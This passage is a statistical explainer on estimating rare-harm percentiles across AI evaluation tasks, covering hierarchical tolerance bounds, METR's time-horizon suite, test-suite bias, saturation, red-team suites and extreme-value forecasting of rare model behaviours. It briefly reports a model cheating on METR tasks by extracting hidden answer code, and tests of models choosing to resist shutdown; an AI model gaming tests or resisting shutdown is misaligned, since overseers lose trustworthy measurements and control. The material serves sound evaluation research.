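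Krishnamoorthy and Mathew (2004), in *One-Sided Tolerance Limits in Balanced and Unbalanced One-Way Random Models*, show how to calculate a tolerance bound from this model. For g groups of m tasks, the data give an overall mean x̄, a sum of squares between groups and a sum of squares within groups. A computer repeats these steps thousands of times:

1. Divide the sum of squares between groups by a random chi-squared value with g − 1 degrees of freedom, and call the result B.
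2. Divide the sum of squares within groups by a random chi-squared value with g(m − 1) degrees of freedom, and call the result W.
3. Draw a standard normal value Z and calculate x̄ + Z√(B/gm) − 1.645√([B + (m − 1)W]/m).

Each repetition produces a plausible value for the fifth percentile, and the bound is the value that 95% of these results exceed. A shortcut formula from the same paper gives 0.15 runs for the ten tasks in five pairs, close to the 0.13 from the effective sample size.

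Krishnamoorthy and Mathew simulated how tight such bounds are. The table adapts their results to a 95% lower bound for the tenth percentile. Each figure is the bound's average distance below the mean, in standard deviations. The true tenth percentile is 1.28 standard deviations below the mean.

| Groups × tasks per group | Total tasks | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 6 | 4.70 | 5.24 | 5.47 |
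| 3 × 1,000 | 3,000 | 1.34 | 4.05 | 5.32 |
| 10 × 2 | 20 | 2.06 | 2.16 | 2.27 |
| 10 × 10 | 100 | 1.56 | 1.97 | 2.26 |
| 35 × 25 | 875 | 1.36 | 1.57 | 1.71 |

When half the variation is between groups, 20 tasks in ten pairs give a much tighter bound than 3,000 tasks in three groups.

In Vangel's composites data, treating the 31 specimens as independent would overstate the bound, giving about 287 instead of 272, because batches account for about 55% of the variance. Another of his examples has three batches from one manufacturer and two from another. Analysed separately, the manufacturers' bounds are 52.8 and 34.6, and the second is so low mainly because two batches give little information about how batches vary. Analysing them together, on the assumption that the manufacturers have different means but the same variability, raises the bounds to 59.4 and 71.9. An evaluator with a few groups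 in each of several domains could likewise assume that variability is the same in every domain, but would have to justify that assumption.

The model can also separate measurement error from real variation between tasks if each group is a single task and its members are repeated estimates of that task's threshold. Krishnamoorthy and Mathew give a second bound for this purpose, which covers the groups' true values rather than the individual measurements.

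### One task per group, and other methods without a curve

An evaluator who does not want to assume a normal distribution can pick one task at random from each group and discard the rest. If the groups are independent, so are the chosen tasks, and the 59-task rule becomes a 59-group rule. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas, 2018) points out that this method ignores most of the data and that another random choice could give a different answer.

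They also tried repeating the random choice many times and combining the results. In theory, this can double the limits' failure rate from 5% to 10%, but in practice the rate stayed near 5%. Another method averages the groups' distributions and takes the percentile of the averaged distribution, but it is only guaranteed to work as the number of groups becomes large. A third sets limits within each group and then across groups. It needs at least 79 groups of 79 observations for a two-sided 95% range, and it was too cautious.

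*Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) gives a method that uses every observation and keeps an exact guarantee. It requires only that the groups are interchangeable and that the observations within each group are interchangeable. With K groups, each group gets a total weight of 1/(K + 1), divided equally among its tasks, and the remaining 1/(K + 1) goes to the worst possible value, here a threshold of zero. The limit is the highest value with no more than 5% of the weight below it. With 19 groups, this is the lowest observed threshold. With 39 groups of ten tasks, it is the eleventh-lowest of the 390 thresholds.

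This limit needs fewer groups than the 59-group rule because its guarantee is weaker. Like the limit of 9.7 runs for the ten tasks, it covers one new task, here from a new group, on average over repeated samples. The average also doesn't show how the risk is spread across groups. A 5% failure rate could mean that 5% of the tasks in every group fall below the limit, or that all the tasks in one group out of 20 do.

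Giving every group the same weight also changes which population the result describes. A group with three tasks counts as much as one with 300, so the percentile applies to tasks drawn by choosing a group at random and then a task within it. If users mostly ask for tasks from a few groups, the evaluator has to reweight the groups to match. If users only ask for tasks from groups already tested, the problem is easier, because the evaluator can estimate each group's distribution and does not have to guess what an untested group would look like. Dunn and colleagues therefore treat this case separately.

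Evaluators who have not yet chosen their tasks can avoid much of the loss. In both of Ané's examples, 15 well-chosen species gave almost as large an effective sample as the whole tree. Ané chose them from the tree alone, before looking at the trait, and favoured species whose lines had split off early. For tasks in groups, the number per group that gives the most precise mean for a fixed budget is

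m = √[(C/c)(1 − ρ)/ρ],

where C is the cost of setting up a new group and c is the cost of adding one task to it. With ρ = 0.5 and a new group costing ten times as much as a task, this is about three tasks per group. If a new group costs no more than a task, it is one.

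## Do AI test suites resemble a random sample of tasks?

AI test suites are rarely random samples. Designers usually pick tasks that they can grade automatically, that are hard for current models, or that they expect to expose a weakness. A fifth percentile calculated from such a suite describes the tasks the designers picked, and applying it to the tasks people give the system requires further evidence.

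A percentile "of tasks" is well defined only if the evaluator has described the population, drawn tasks from it by a known procedure and decided how much each task counts. For a hospital, the population might be every request its staff sent to the system in March. If the evaluator drew 200 requests from that log with equal chances, common kinds of request would appear in proportion to their use. If the evaluator instead drew from a list of kinds of request, rare and common kinds would have equal chances, so the evaluator would have to weight each kind by how often staff make it.

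The fifth percentile can be very sensitive to the mix of tasks. In the invented population with two groups, vulnerable tasks have thresholds around 10 runs and the others around 3,200. If 3% of the tasks are vulnerable, the fifth percentile is about 770 runs. If 6% are vulnerable, it falls to about 20 runs, although no task has become less safe. A designer could make this change by replacing three of the other tasks in a suite of 100 with vulnerable ones.

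The estimated fifth percentile also depends on how heavily each task is weighted. Suppose tasks 1 and 2 of the original ten each account for 20% of a firm's use, and the other eight for 7.5% each. A log-normal curve with the weighted mean and standard deviation has a fifth percentile of 8.3 runs, compared with 17.9 when all tasks count equally. If tasks 9 and 10 have the 20% weights instead, it is 26 runs. Unequal weights also reduce precision. In both weighted examples, the ten tasks provide as much information about a mean as eight equally weighted ones.

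Few safety tests include such weights. In *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 tests and found that 81% covered only risks their designers had defined in advance. When they combined failure rates with estimates of how often the relevant requests occur in real use, systems with similar test scores could differ about tenfold in estimated risk.

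### METR's task suite

METR's suite for measuring time horizons is well documented, but it is not a random sample of tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. The suite measures capability, not harm, and a longer horizon does not by itself mean a less safe system. But METR, like anyone estimating harm across tasks, has to generalise from a limited set, so its results show how much the choice of tasks can matter.

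The current version of METR's test suite has 228 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes them as "thought to be sampled from some relevant task distribution", but METR did not draw them from a list of real work. In a January post on the limits of the time-horizon measure, METR (2026) said that it mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in one or two years, and that this could introduce selection bias. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can do all the intellectual work a person can do in two hours.

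The tasks are also less messy than most work. METR rates each one on 16 "messiness" factors, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the mean score is 3.2 and that no task scores above 8. If agents cause most harm in messy situations, a suite like this would contain few of the tasks that determine a fifth percentile.

METR created the current version of its test suite by adding 73 tasks to the previous 170, removing 15 and updating 53. METR (2026) thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it didn't use rigid criteria to select them. With the new suite, METR estimates that time horizons have doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with every 109 days under the old suite.

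### How much the choice of tasks matters

In March 2026, METR published an analysis of how its results depend on the tasks and the statistical model, and concluded that the choice of tasks was the largest source of uncertainty. To account for chance in that choice, METR computes its intervals by resampling task families, then tasks within families, then attempts at each task.

| Source of uncertainty or change | Effect on the 50% horizon |
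|---|---|
| Chance in which tasks are in the suite | Often a factor of 2 in either direction |
| Leaving out the public tasks | 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6, usually within 5–10% for other models |
| Other reasonable success curves | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Correcting for noise in task lengths | Perhaps 30% lower for leading models, with a range of 0 to 60% |
| Capping task lengths at eight hours | 10–15% lower for recent models |
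| Leaving out the 66 shortest-format tasks (SWAA) | Less than 10% |

Removing the 34 public tasks reduced Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, while removing 66 short tasks hardly changed it. The large drop came mainly from RE-Bench, a group of five long research tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100% of attempts, while its predecessor had succeeded in 0% to 50%. METR considered whether Opus 4.6 had an advantage because these tasks were public, but Anthropic said it had not trained on them, and simple checks showed no sign that the model had memorised them. Like this horizon, a fifth percentile can depend heavily on a few tasks, namely those near the lower tail.

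Results on tasks far from the horizon can also shift the estimate. METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. The estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed results were strictly better than the real ones, because the fitted curve became steeper. In the ten-task example, making the safest task even safer lowered the estimated fifth percentile for a similar reason.

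METR weights each task by one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 tasks therefore has four times the total weight of a single-task family, instead of 16 times. This limits the influence of large groups of similar tasks, but the weights do not reflect how often people do each kind of work.

METR's test suite is also weak on long tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* notes that only five of the 31 tasks METR puts at eight hours or more have measured human times, and the rest have estimates. The Decoder reports that only five tasks are 16 hours or longer. METR's interval for a leading model therefore depends on resampling the same few tasks.

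### Tasks of equal length that differ in difficulty

METR also reports an 80% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds four times in five. If h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope of the fitted curve, then

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β).

The slope affects the 80% horizon the way the standard deviation affects a fifth percentile. METR's figures for Opus 4.6 imply a slope of about 0.6 and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Doubling the slope to 1.2 with the same 50% horizon would raise the 80% horizon to nearly four hours.

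The blog post *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long because METR left out variation in difficulty among tasks of the same length. Suppose three kinds of two-hour task are equally common, and a model succeeds at 99% of the easy ones, 90% of the average ones and 50% of the hard ones. Its success rate on a task of average difficulty, which the post calls the "typical" rate, is 90%, but its success rate on a random two-hour task, the "marginal" rate, is only about 80%. Using a statistical model in which every task has its own difficulty, the post estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's marginal 80% horizon was 0.8 minutes, compared with the roughly 15 minutes METR reported.

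METR staff replied in the comments that their method was closer to the marginal rate. They fit the curve to all attempts at all tasks, so hard tasks lower the success rate at their length and flatten the slope. They do not calculate an average difficulty for each length, which the typical rate would require. The post's author accepted that "typical" was the wrong word for METR's method, but did not agree that the method gives the marginal rate.

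The size of the error is still uncertain. For a recent model, probably Claude Opus 4.5, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes, while the post's marginal estimate was about 5 minutes. A statistician who works with METR had built another Bayesian model that also used the marginal definition, but its 80% horizons for leading models were about twice as long as METR's. The statistician suggested the post's model had treated noise in estimated human times as real variation in difficulty.

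The same problem can arise when an evaluator predicts harm thresholds from a task's length or subject. A prediction for the average task in each subject leaves out the variation within subjects, so a low percentile calculated from those predictions would usually be too high.

### One scoring rule and three horizons

In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended on how cheating was scored. METR defined cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had tested with the same agent software.

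| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The interval for the usual rule contains neither of the other two estimates, because it accounts for random variation in the tasks and attempts but not for the choice of scoring rule. Discarding the attempts also changed the sample of tasks, leaving METR with no data on several informative long ones. METR does not regard any of the three estimates as a robust measurement.

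A harm evaluation needs similar rules. Suppose an agent opens a confidential file without permission but doesn't send it to anyone. If the evaluator counts opening the file as harm, every task in which it happens gets a lower threshold. If that rule doesn't match the harm the user cares about, those tasks share an error. Because the error affects only some tasks, it could also change the shape of the distribution. The evaluator should therefore recalculate the fifth percentile under each reasonable rule.

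### Accuracy on a fixed test and on similar questions

METR's intervals reflect how the estimate would vary with a different set of tasks. For many AI evaluations, it is unclear whether the intervals do this. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by distinguishing benchmark accuracy, which applies to a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which applies to all similar questions. The report compares 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond (science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning problems) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages).

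An invented test of 200 questions shows why the intervals differ. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of answering each of 150 questions correctly and a 15% chance on each of the other 50. Its accuracy is 75%. The table gives the margin on either side of that figure in a 95% interval.

| Answers per question | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±3.6 points | ±6.0 points |
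| 10 | ±1.1 points | ±4.9 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | ±4.8 points |

Collecting more answers to each question eventually removes all uncertainty about benchmark accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on the fixed test. It does little to reduce uncertainty about generalized accuracy, the model's accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, because a 200-question test might include too many easy ones. The usual formula, which divides the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions, is suitable for generalized accuracy, but NIST points out that it makes intervals too wide for benchmark accuracy. A hierarchical model can give narrower intervals for generalized accuracy if its extra assumptions hold.

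Generalized accuracy still doesn't show how a model performs in use. Keller and colleagues define the wider population as questions similar to those in the test, so the test determines the population. If a suite contains only tidy programming tasks, the wider interval applies to other such tasks, but not to a hospital's requests.

Designers also cannot rely on their own judgement of difficulty to make a suite representative. On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the 22 models. NIST suggests that different questions may be hard for people and for models, or that the labels may be inaccurate. Labels for how dangerous a task is could have the same problem.

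### How alike are tasks in the same group?

The tasks in a large suite may come from only a few sources. Published intraclass correlations range from almost zero to about 0.9, depending on what the tasks in a group have in common.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) studied GSM-Symbolic, which generates many versions of each mathematics problem from a template. Results on versions of the same template had a correlation of about 0.74. The score had a standard deviation of 2.65 percentage points when the sample contained one problem from each of 100 templates, and 9.24 points when it contained ten problems from each of ten templates.

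The programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 software projects. The typical correlation within a project was only 0.034, but 40 tasks from two projects still gave only about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random. Giving each project an equal chance of being drawn also lowered the average score by 3 to 4 points, because small projects then counted as much as large ones.

*DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests advice on maintaining industrial equipment and generates about 45 questions from each rule. Across 30 models, the correlation among questions from the same rule averaged 0.896, so 45 questions gave little more information than one. By contrast, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found a median correlation of 0.001 within the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test. That figure is for differences between two models' scores on the same question,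 so it probably understates the correlation in a single model's scores.

If 200 tasks came in 20 groups of ten, the effective sample size for estimating a mean would be 26 if tasks within a group were as correlated as those from the same GSM-Symbolic template, and about 150 if they were as correlated as those from the same SWE-bench project. All of these correlations are for whether answers were correct. Harm thresholds could be correlated differently, so an evaluator should estimate the correlation from harm data where possible.

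### What saturated tasks do to the tail

A task is *saturated* when nearly every model passes it or nearly every model fails it, so it no longer distinguishes between models. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Ellison, Lee and colleagues (August 2026), found that many biology tasks were no longer informative, though some difficult ones still were. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks thought to be relevant to real-world risks. Epoch AI reports that the publicly described biological risk tests have all saturated rapidly. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) notes that ceiling effects are substantial in safety tests too.

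Researchers comparing models often remove saturated questions. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected answers from up to 192 models to more than 5,000 questions in eight safety tests, and dropped the questions on which the models did not differ. They also showed that 75 selected questions could estimate the models' main safety traits almost as well as the full set. Removing uninformative questions makes sense for ranking models, but an evaluator estimating a percentile across tasks should keep them, because a task that never causes harm is still part of the population.

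Suppose an evaluator adds ten tasks to the original ten, and each new task produces no harm in about 4,300 runs. The evaluator knows only that the new tasks' thresholds exceed 1,000 runs. Leaving these tasks out gives a fifth percentile of 17.9 runs, entering them as "above 1,000" gives about 34, and treating them as exactly 1,000 gives about 56. Only entering them as "above 1,000" uses what the evaluator knows about all 20 tasks. But the new tasks give almost no information about the shape of the lower tail, so the estimate of that shape still depends on the few tasks with low thresholds.

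Saturation at the harmful end is more serious. If all 20 runs of a task cause harm, the 95% lower limit for its harm rate is 86%, and the threshold is below one run. An evaluator who drops such tasks because every model fails them removes the tail being estimated. In the two-group population with 6% vulnerable tasks, dropping all the vulnerable tasks would raise the fifth percentile from about 20 runs to about 1,000. In a biology test where a correct answer counts as harmful, the tasks that every model now solves are saturated at the harmful end.

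### Suites built to find failures

Red teams look for ways to make a system misbehave, so they choose tasks that they expect to cause harm. Suppose 3% of tasks in the two-group population are vulnerable, and red teams are ten times as likely to select a vulnerable task as any other. Vulnerable tasks then make up 24% of the suite, and the suite's fifth percentile is about 6 runs instead of the population's 770.

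If the evaluator knew the factor of ten, they could recover the original percentile by giving each vulnerable task a tenth of the weight of the others. But red-teamers seldom know how likely they were to think of a particular task. Weighting also can't account for tasks that had no chance of selection. Qiu drew 40 tasks from a single software project, but only three of the 12 projects had that many, so no weights could make the sample represent the other nine.

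The percentile from a red-team suite may not be a cautious lower limit for ordinary use. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) explains that a system might cause harm only on a kind of request that is almost absent from the suite but makes up most of its real use. Without an assumption that links the suite's requests to those in real use, even a perfect result on the suite sets no upper limit on harm in use.

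Kaur, who works at the research lab of a security company, also compared the prompts in two red-team suites, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. By two measures, the red-team prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. But the real queries came from ordinary use, so the suites could still resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare the suites with.

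An evaluator can look for weaknesses and still estimate a percentile for real use by setting each task's chance of selection in advance. For example, if requests to delete files make up 5% of a firm's use, the evaluator could draw 50 of them at random, along with 50 random requests of other kinds. To match each group's share of real use, each deletion request would get a weight of 0.1 and each other request a weight of 1.9. A simple random sample of 100 requests would include only about five deletions, too few to show how thresholds vary among them.

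## Can the estimate reach cases rarer than any that were tested?

An evaluator can extend an estimate to cases rarer than any in the test only by assuming how the distribution continues beyond the data. Suppose one query in a million makes a system cause harm on almost every run. A test of 1,000 random queries has a 0.1% chance of including such a query, so it would almost certainly miss the weakness. If all 1,000 pass, the evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than one query in 334 is this dangerous. Under the distribution-free rule that requires 59 tasks for the fifth percentile, lowering that bound to one in a million would take about three million queries.

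Fitted curves extend to cases rarer than any tested, but their estimates differ more as the cases get rarer. When fitted to the ten tasks in the example, the log-normal curve puts 0.03% of tasks below a threshold of one run, the log-logistic curve 0.3% and the Weibull curve 1.5%.

### Three shapes for the highest value

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the highest and lowest values in large samples. Engineers use it to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. The tasks with the lowest harm thresholds have the highest harm probabilities, so its methods for the highest values apply to them.

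If n values are independent draws from a distribution F, the highest is at most u only when all of them are:

P(highest ≤ u) = F(u)^n

As n grows, the highest value tends to rise, so statisticians rescale it by subtracting one constant and dividing by another. If the rescaled distribution settles into a fixed shape, that shape belongs to one of three families:

- *Fréchet*, when the tail falls as a power of the value. Cases ten times rarer are then higher by a constant factor.
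- *Gumbel*, when the tail falls roughly exponentially. For an exactly exponential tail, cases ten times rarer are higher by a constant amount.
- *Reverse Weibull*, when the values have a fixed upper limit, as in a uniform distribution, and crowd towards it.

A single formula, exp[−(1 + ξz)^(−1/ξ)], covers all three distributions. The shape parameter ξ is positive for the Fréchet and negative for the reverse Weibull. As ξ approaches zero, the formula becomes the Gumbel distribution, exp(−e^(−z)).

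The Gumbel family applies if the cases are independent draws from one distribution, a limit exists and the tail is of the exponential kind. The theory does not determine which family a set of harm probabilities belongs to. The sample must also reach far enough into the tail for the limit to be a good approximation. The normal distribution belongs to the Gumbel family, but its tail is not exactly exponential. One value in 100 lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, and one in 1,000 more than 3.09. If the tail were exactly exponential, each further factor of ten would add the same step, giving 5.38 for one in a million. The correct figure is 4.75, and only one value in 27 million exceeds 5.38.

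### A straight line through the ten highest scores

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, apply the Gumbel case to language models. For each query, they measure the probability p that the model's answer shows a chosen behaviour. This is the harm rate per run, with the query as the task. They then convert it to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score has no upper limit, so a line through the scores never gives a probability above 1. The reason given for expecting a straight line is an analogy with training. When developers train a model for longer, the logarithm of its prediction error falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of the computing power used, and trying more queries resembles longer training. This makes a straight line plausible but does not prove it.

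If S(ψ) is the share of queries with a score above ψ, the method assumes that in the upper tail

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b.

The evaluator fits a and b to the ten highest scores by ordinary least squares. Setting S to 1/n gives the score that one query in n exceeds, which serves as the forecast for the highest of n queries:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

(The paper prints this formula with the wrong sign for b.)

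Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 queries, and the fitted line gives a probability of 0.1% for the one-in-100 query and 1% for the one-in-1,000 query. Then a is −5.68 and b is −15.58. Each tenfold increase in queries raises the score by 0.405, which multiplies −ln p by two thirds.

| Number of queries | Score | Highest probability | Harm threshold, runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.93 | 0.1% | 693 |
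| 1,000 | −1.53 | 1% | 69 |
| 10,000 | −1.12 | 4.6% | 15 |
| 100,000 | −0.72 | 13% | 5.0 |
| 1,000,000 | −0.31 | 26% | 2.4 |

The last three rows are extrapolations. Even if the tail is exactly straight, the best possible estimate of its slope from ten points has a standard error of about a third of the slope. The forecast for a million queries would be 13% if the score rose a third more slowly, and 40% if it rose a third faster. A normal distribution of scores that matched the first two rows would give 15%.

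### How large the forecast errors were

In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. For most forecasts, p was the probability that the model would respond with one fixed sentence containing harmful information, which they could calculate exactly without sampling answers. They tested two Claude models from 2024 and the corresponding base models, which had no safety training. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

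They also forecast the share of queries whose probability of a harmful answer is above a given level, and the chance of at least one harmful answer when each query runs once. That chance can be high even if no single query is very likely to produce a harmful answer.

The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so 1 means a factor of ten. The alternative method fits a normal distribution to all the scores.

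| Forecast | Straight line | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a given probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50. According to Jones and colleagues, 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the true value. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 2,500, averaged on a logarithmic scale. Forecasts from the line were too low in 34% of cases, and those from the normal distribution were too low in 72%. This comparison does not show how much of the improvement comes from the Gumbel assumption, because the line uses only the ten highest scores and the normal distribution uses all of them.

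Errors were smaller when the probabilities were higher. In one test, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing a key term. Forecasts of the highest probability had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of 1.5, compared with 0.47, a factor of three, when the highest value already seen was used as the forecast. In another test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about actions such as resisting a shutdown, with up to 100,000 different standing instructions. Forecasts of its highest probability of choosing the misaligned action were wrong by 0.05 on average, or by 0.14 when no instruction in the evaluation set had raised the probability above one half.

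These forecasts extend at most three orders of magnitude beyond the evaluation set, and they were checked on queries from the same source. Nobody has checked a forecast across six orders of magnitude, such as one from 1,000 queries to a billion.

### Where the straight line fails

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found large errors in much shorter extrapolations. They used prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that a model's answer began with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast for 2,050 prompts, made from 250 others, was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude.

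They trace the error to several causes. Some of it is noise that would remain even if the tail were perfectly straight, because the true rarity of the highest tested score is unknown. With ten points, this noise makes the forecast too high on average, which may be why Jones and colleagues had more overestimates than underestimates. Curvature in the tail can make the forecast too high or too low.

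The forecast can also be far too low if the evaluation set lacks a rare kind of case. Schwarzer and Niekum built an example in which a simulated agent crosses a grid to reach a goal, and about 0.15% of the layouts contain many traps. An evaluation set of 96 layouts has an 87% chance of containing no such layouts, while a deployment set of 1,920 contains about three on average. Scores on ordinary layouts carry little information about the ones with many traps, so fitting a better line to them would not help. Schwarzer and Niekum instead trained the agent to make the tail of its scores easier to forecast, which reduced the squared error by a factor of 14.

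More data does not always remove the error. In a larger WildChat analysis, Schwarzer and Niekum scored prompts by the log-probability of an offensive first word and forecast the highest score among ten times as many prompts. The average forecast was too low with 1,000 evaluation prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000. Schwarzer and Niekum suspect that the scores approach an upper limit deep in the tail, while the line used to forecast them keeps rising.

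Evaluation and real use may also differ. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by common overall measures and still have very different one-in-n values when n is large. An evaluator who can bound the difference in the tail can allow for it. If high-risk queries are at most ten times as common in use as in the test, forecasting for ten times as many queries covers the difference, though not the other errors.

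### Measuring rare harm directly

A fixed sentence is a poor stand-in for harm, because a model can give the same information in many other words. Angell and colleagues estimate the probability of any harmful answer to a query by *importance sampling*. They draw answers from a second distribution, q, in which harmful answers are more common, and give each one a weight that corrects for this:

estimated p = (1/k) Σ h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

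Here k is the number of sampled answers, p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of answer x under the tested model and under q, and h(x) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose 50 of 500 sampled answers are harmful, and each of the 50 is 1,000 times more likely under q than under the tested model. The estimate is (50/500) × (1/1,000), or one in 10,000. Sampling directly from the tested model would take an average of 10,000 answers to find one harmful one.

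The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples, but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. This check cannot confirm much smaller probabilities, such as the paper's estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹² for one query, because 10,000 ordinary samples would almost certainly contain no harmful answer. If the tested model can give some kind of harmful answer that q hardly ever produces, the estimate will usually be too low, and the error will not be visible in the sample. The method also requires access to the model's weights.

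Importance sampling finds rare answers to a known query. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) searches for rare queries instead, with a method related to the splitting method for agent tasks. The method keeps the worst tenth, say, of a random set of prompts, generates similar prompts that are at least as bad, and repeats. If 30% of the prompts exceed the limit after three such steps, the estimated probability that a random prompt exceeds it is 0.1³ × 0.3, or 0.03%.

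This approach doesn't need the assumption about the tail, but it does require knowing exactly how prompts are generated. Eshra and colleagues generate theirs by turning random numbers into strings of word fragments, and they estimate the probability of excessively long or repetitive answers. They warn that these probabilities are not estimates of how often such answers occur in real use. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that deliberately producing many failures can itself be dangerous when the failures are severe.

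### How noise creates a false tail

When an evaluator estimates each query's probability from repeated runs, the highest estimates are partly luck. Suppose all 1,000 queries in a test have a harm probability of exactly 1%, and the evaluator runs each of them 100 times. About 18 queries will cause harm in four or more runs, and about three of those in five or more. The ten highest estimates will typically be three at 5% and seven at 4%. Extending a line through their scores gives a forecast of 14% for the highest probability among a million queries, although no query's true probability exceeds 1%.

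Noise also distorts a real tail. If the tail is exactly straight and every score has an independent normal error with standard deviation s, the slope stays the same but the share of queries above any high score grows by a factor of

exp(a²s²/2).

In the invented example, a is −5.68. Estimating a 1% probability from 100 runs gives a score error of about 0.2. If every score had an error of that size, queries scoring above any high threshold would seem 1.9 times as common as they are, and the forecast for a million queries would rise from 26% to 30%.

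Comparing a forecast with new data may not expose this problem. In Jones and colleagues' test with sampled answers, the forecasts and the results both came from estimated probabilities, so the same noise could have raised both. An evaluator can run the highest-scoring queries again and estimate their probabilities from the new runs alone. In the example where every query's probability is 1%, the ten highest estimates would fall back to about 1%.

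### Predicting the worst of 7,725 rewordings

Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to predict the worst case among unseen queries. They took 309 requests with 25 rewordings each, 7,725 in all, and randomly assigned 30% to an evaluation set and 70% to a deployment set. The chance that at least one of n new queries has a harm probability above τ is

1 − F(τ)^n,

where F(τ) is the share of evaluation queries with a probability of τ or less. The predictions matched the deployment set well.

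This calculation does not extrapolate beyond the evaluation results, although the paper cites extreme value theory. F(τ) is 1 above the highest result, so the predicted chance of anything worse is zero. The formula also assumes that the queries are independent.

The paper describes splitting the 7,725 rewordings at random and mentions no step to keep rewordings of the same request together. Without such a step, the chance that all 25 rewordings of a given request ended up in the same set is about one in 7,500, and the chance that all 309 requests had rewordings in both sets is 96%. On average, seven or eight of each request's rewordings would be in the evaluation set.

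The result therefore shows that the method can predict results for new wordings of requests it has covered. The result provides little evidence about new requests, because two large random samples from the same pool will resemble each other however the pool was made. If the 25 rewordings had been exact copies, the two sets would almost certainly have had the same highest probability.

A stricter test would keep all rewordings of a request on the same side, with about 93 requests for evaluation and 216 for deployment. With only 93 independent requests, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence that at most 3.2% of requests are worse than the worst one tested. Treating the roughly 2,318 evaluation rewordings as independent would lower that limit to 0.13%.

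### When extreme cases cluster

The *extremal index*, θ, measures how strongly extreme cases cluster. It is between 0 and 1, and for a high limit u,

P(no case exceeds u) ≈ F(u)^(nθ).

θ is 1 for independent cases. More generally, it is usually the reciprocal of the average number of extreme cases in a cluster (Buriticá, Meyer and colleagues, *Some variations on the extremal index*, 2021). In one of the paper's examples, each value is the highest of three successive random numbers, so one very high number produces three high values in a row and θ is 1/3. According to *Extremal clustering in non-stationary random sequences* (2019), Leadbetter established the link with cluster size in 1983. This link holds under broad conditions, though *On limiting cluster size distributions for processes of exceedances for stationary sequences* (2010) cites a counterexample.

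With 25 identical copies of each query, θ is 1/25, because n queries contain only n/25 different ones. Suppose one query in 1,000 exceeds a limit. The chance that at least one query exceeds it is 99.3% among 5,000 independent queries, but 18% if the 5,000 consist of 200 queries with 25 copies each. Both sets average five queries above the limit, but in the second set they come in groups of 25.

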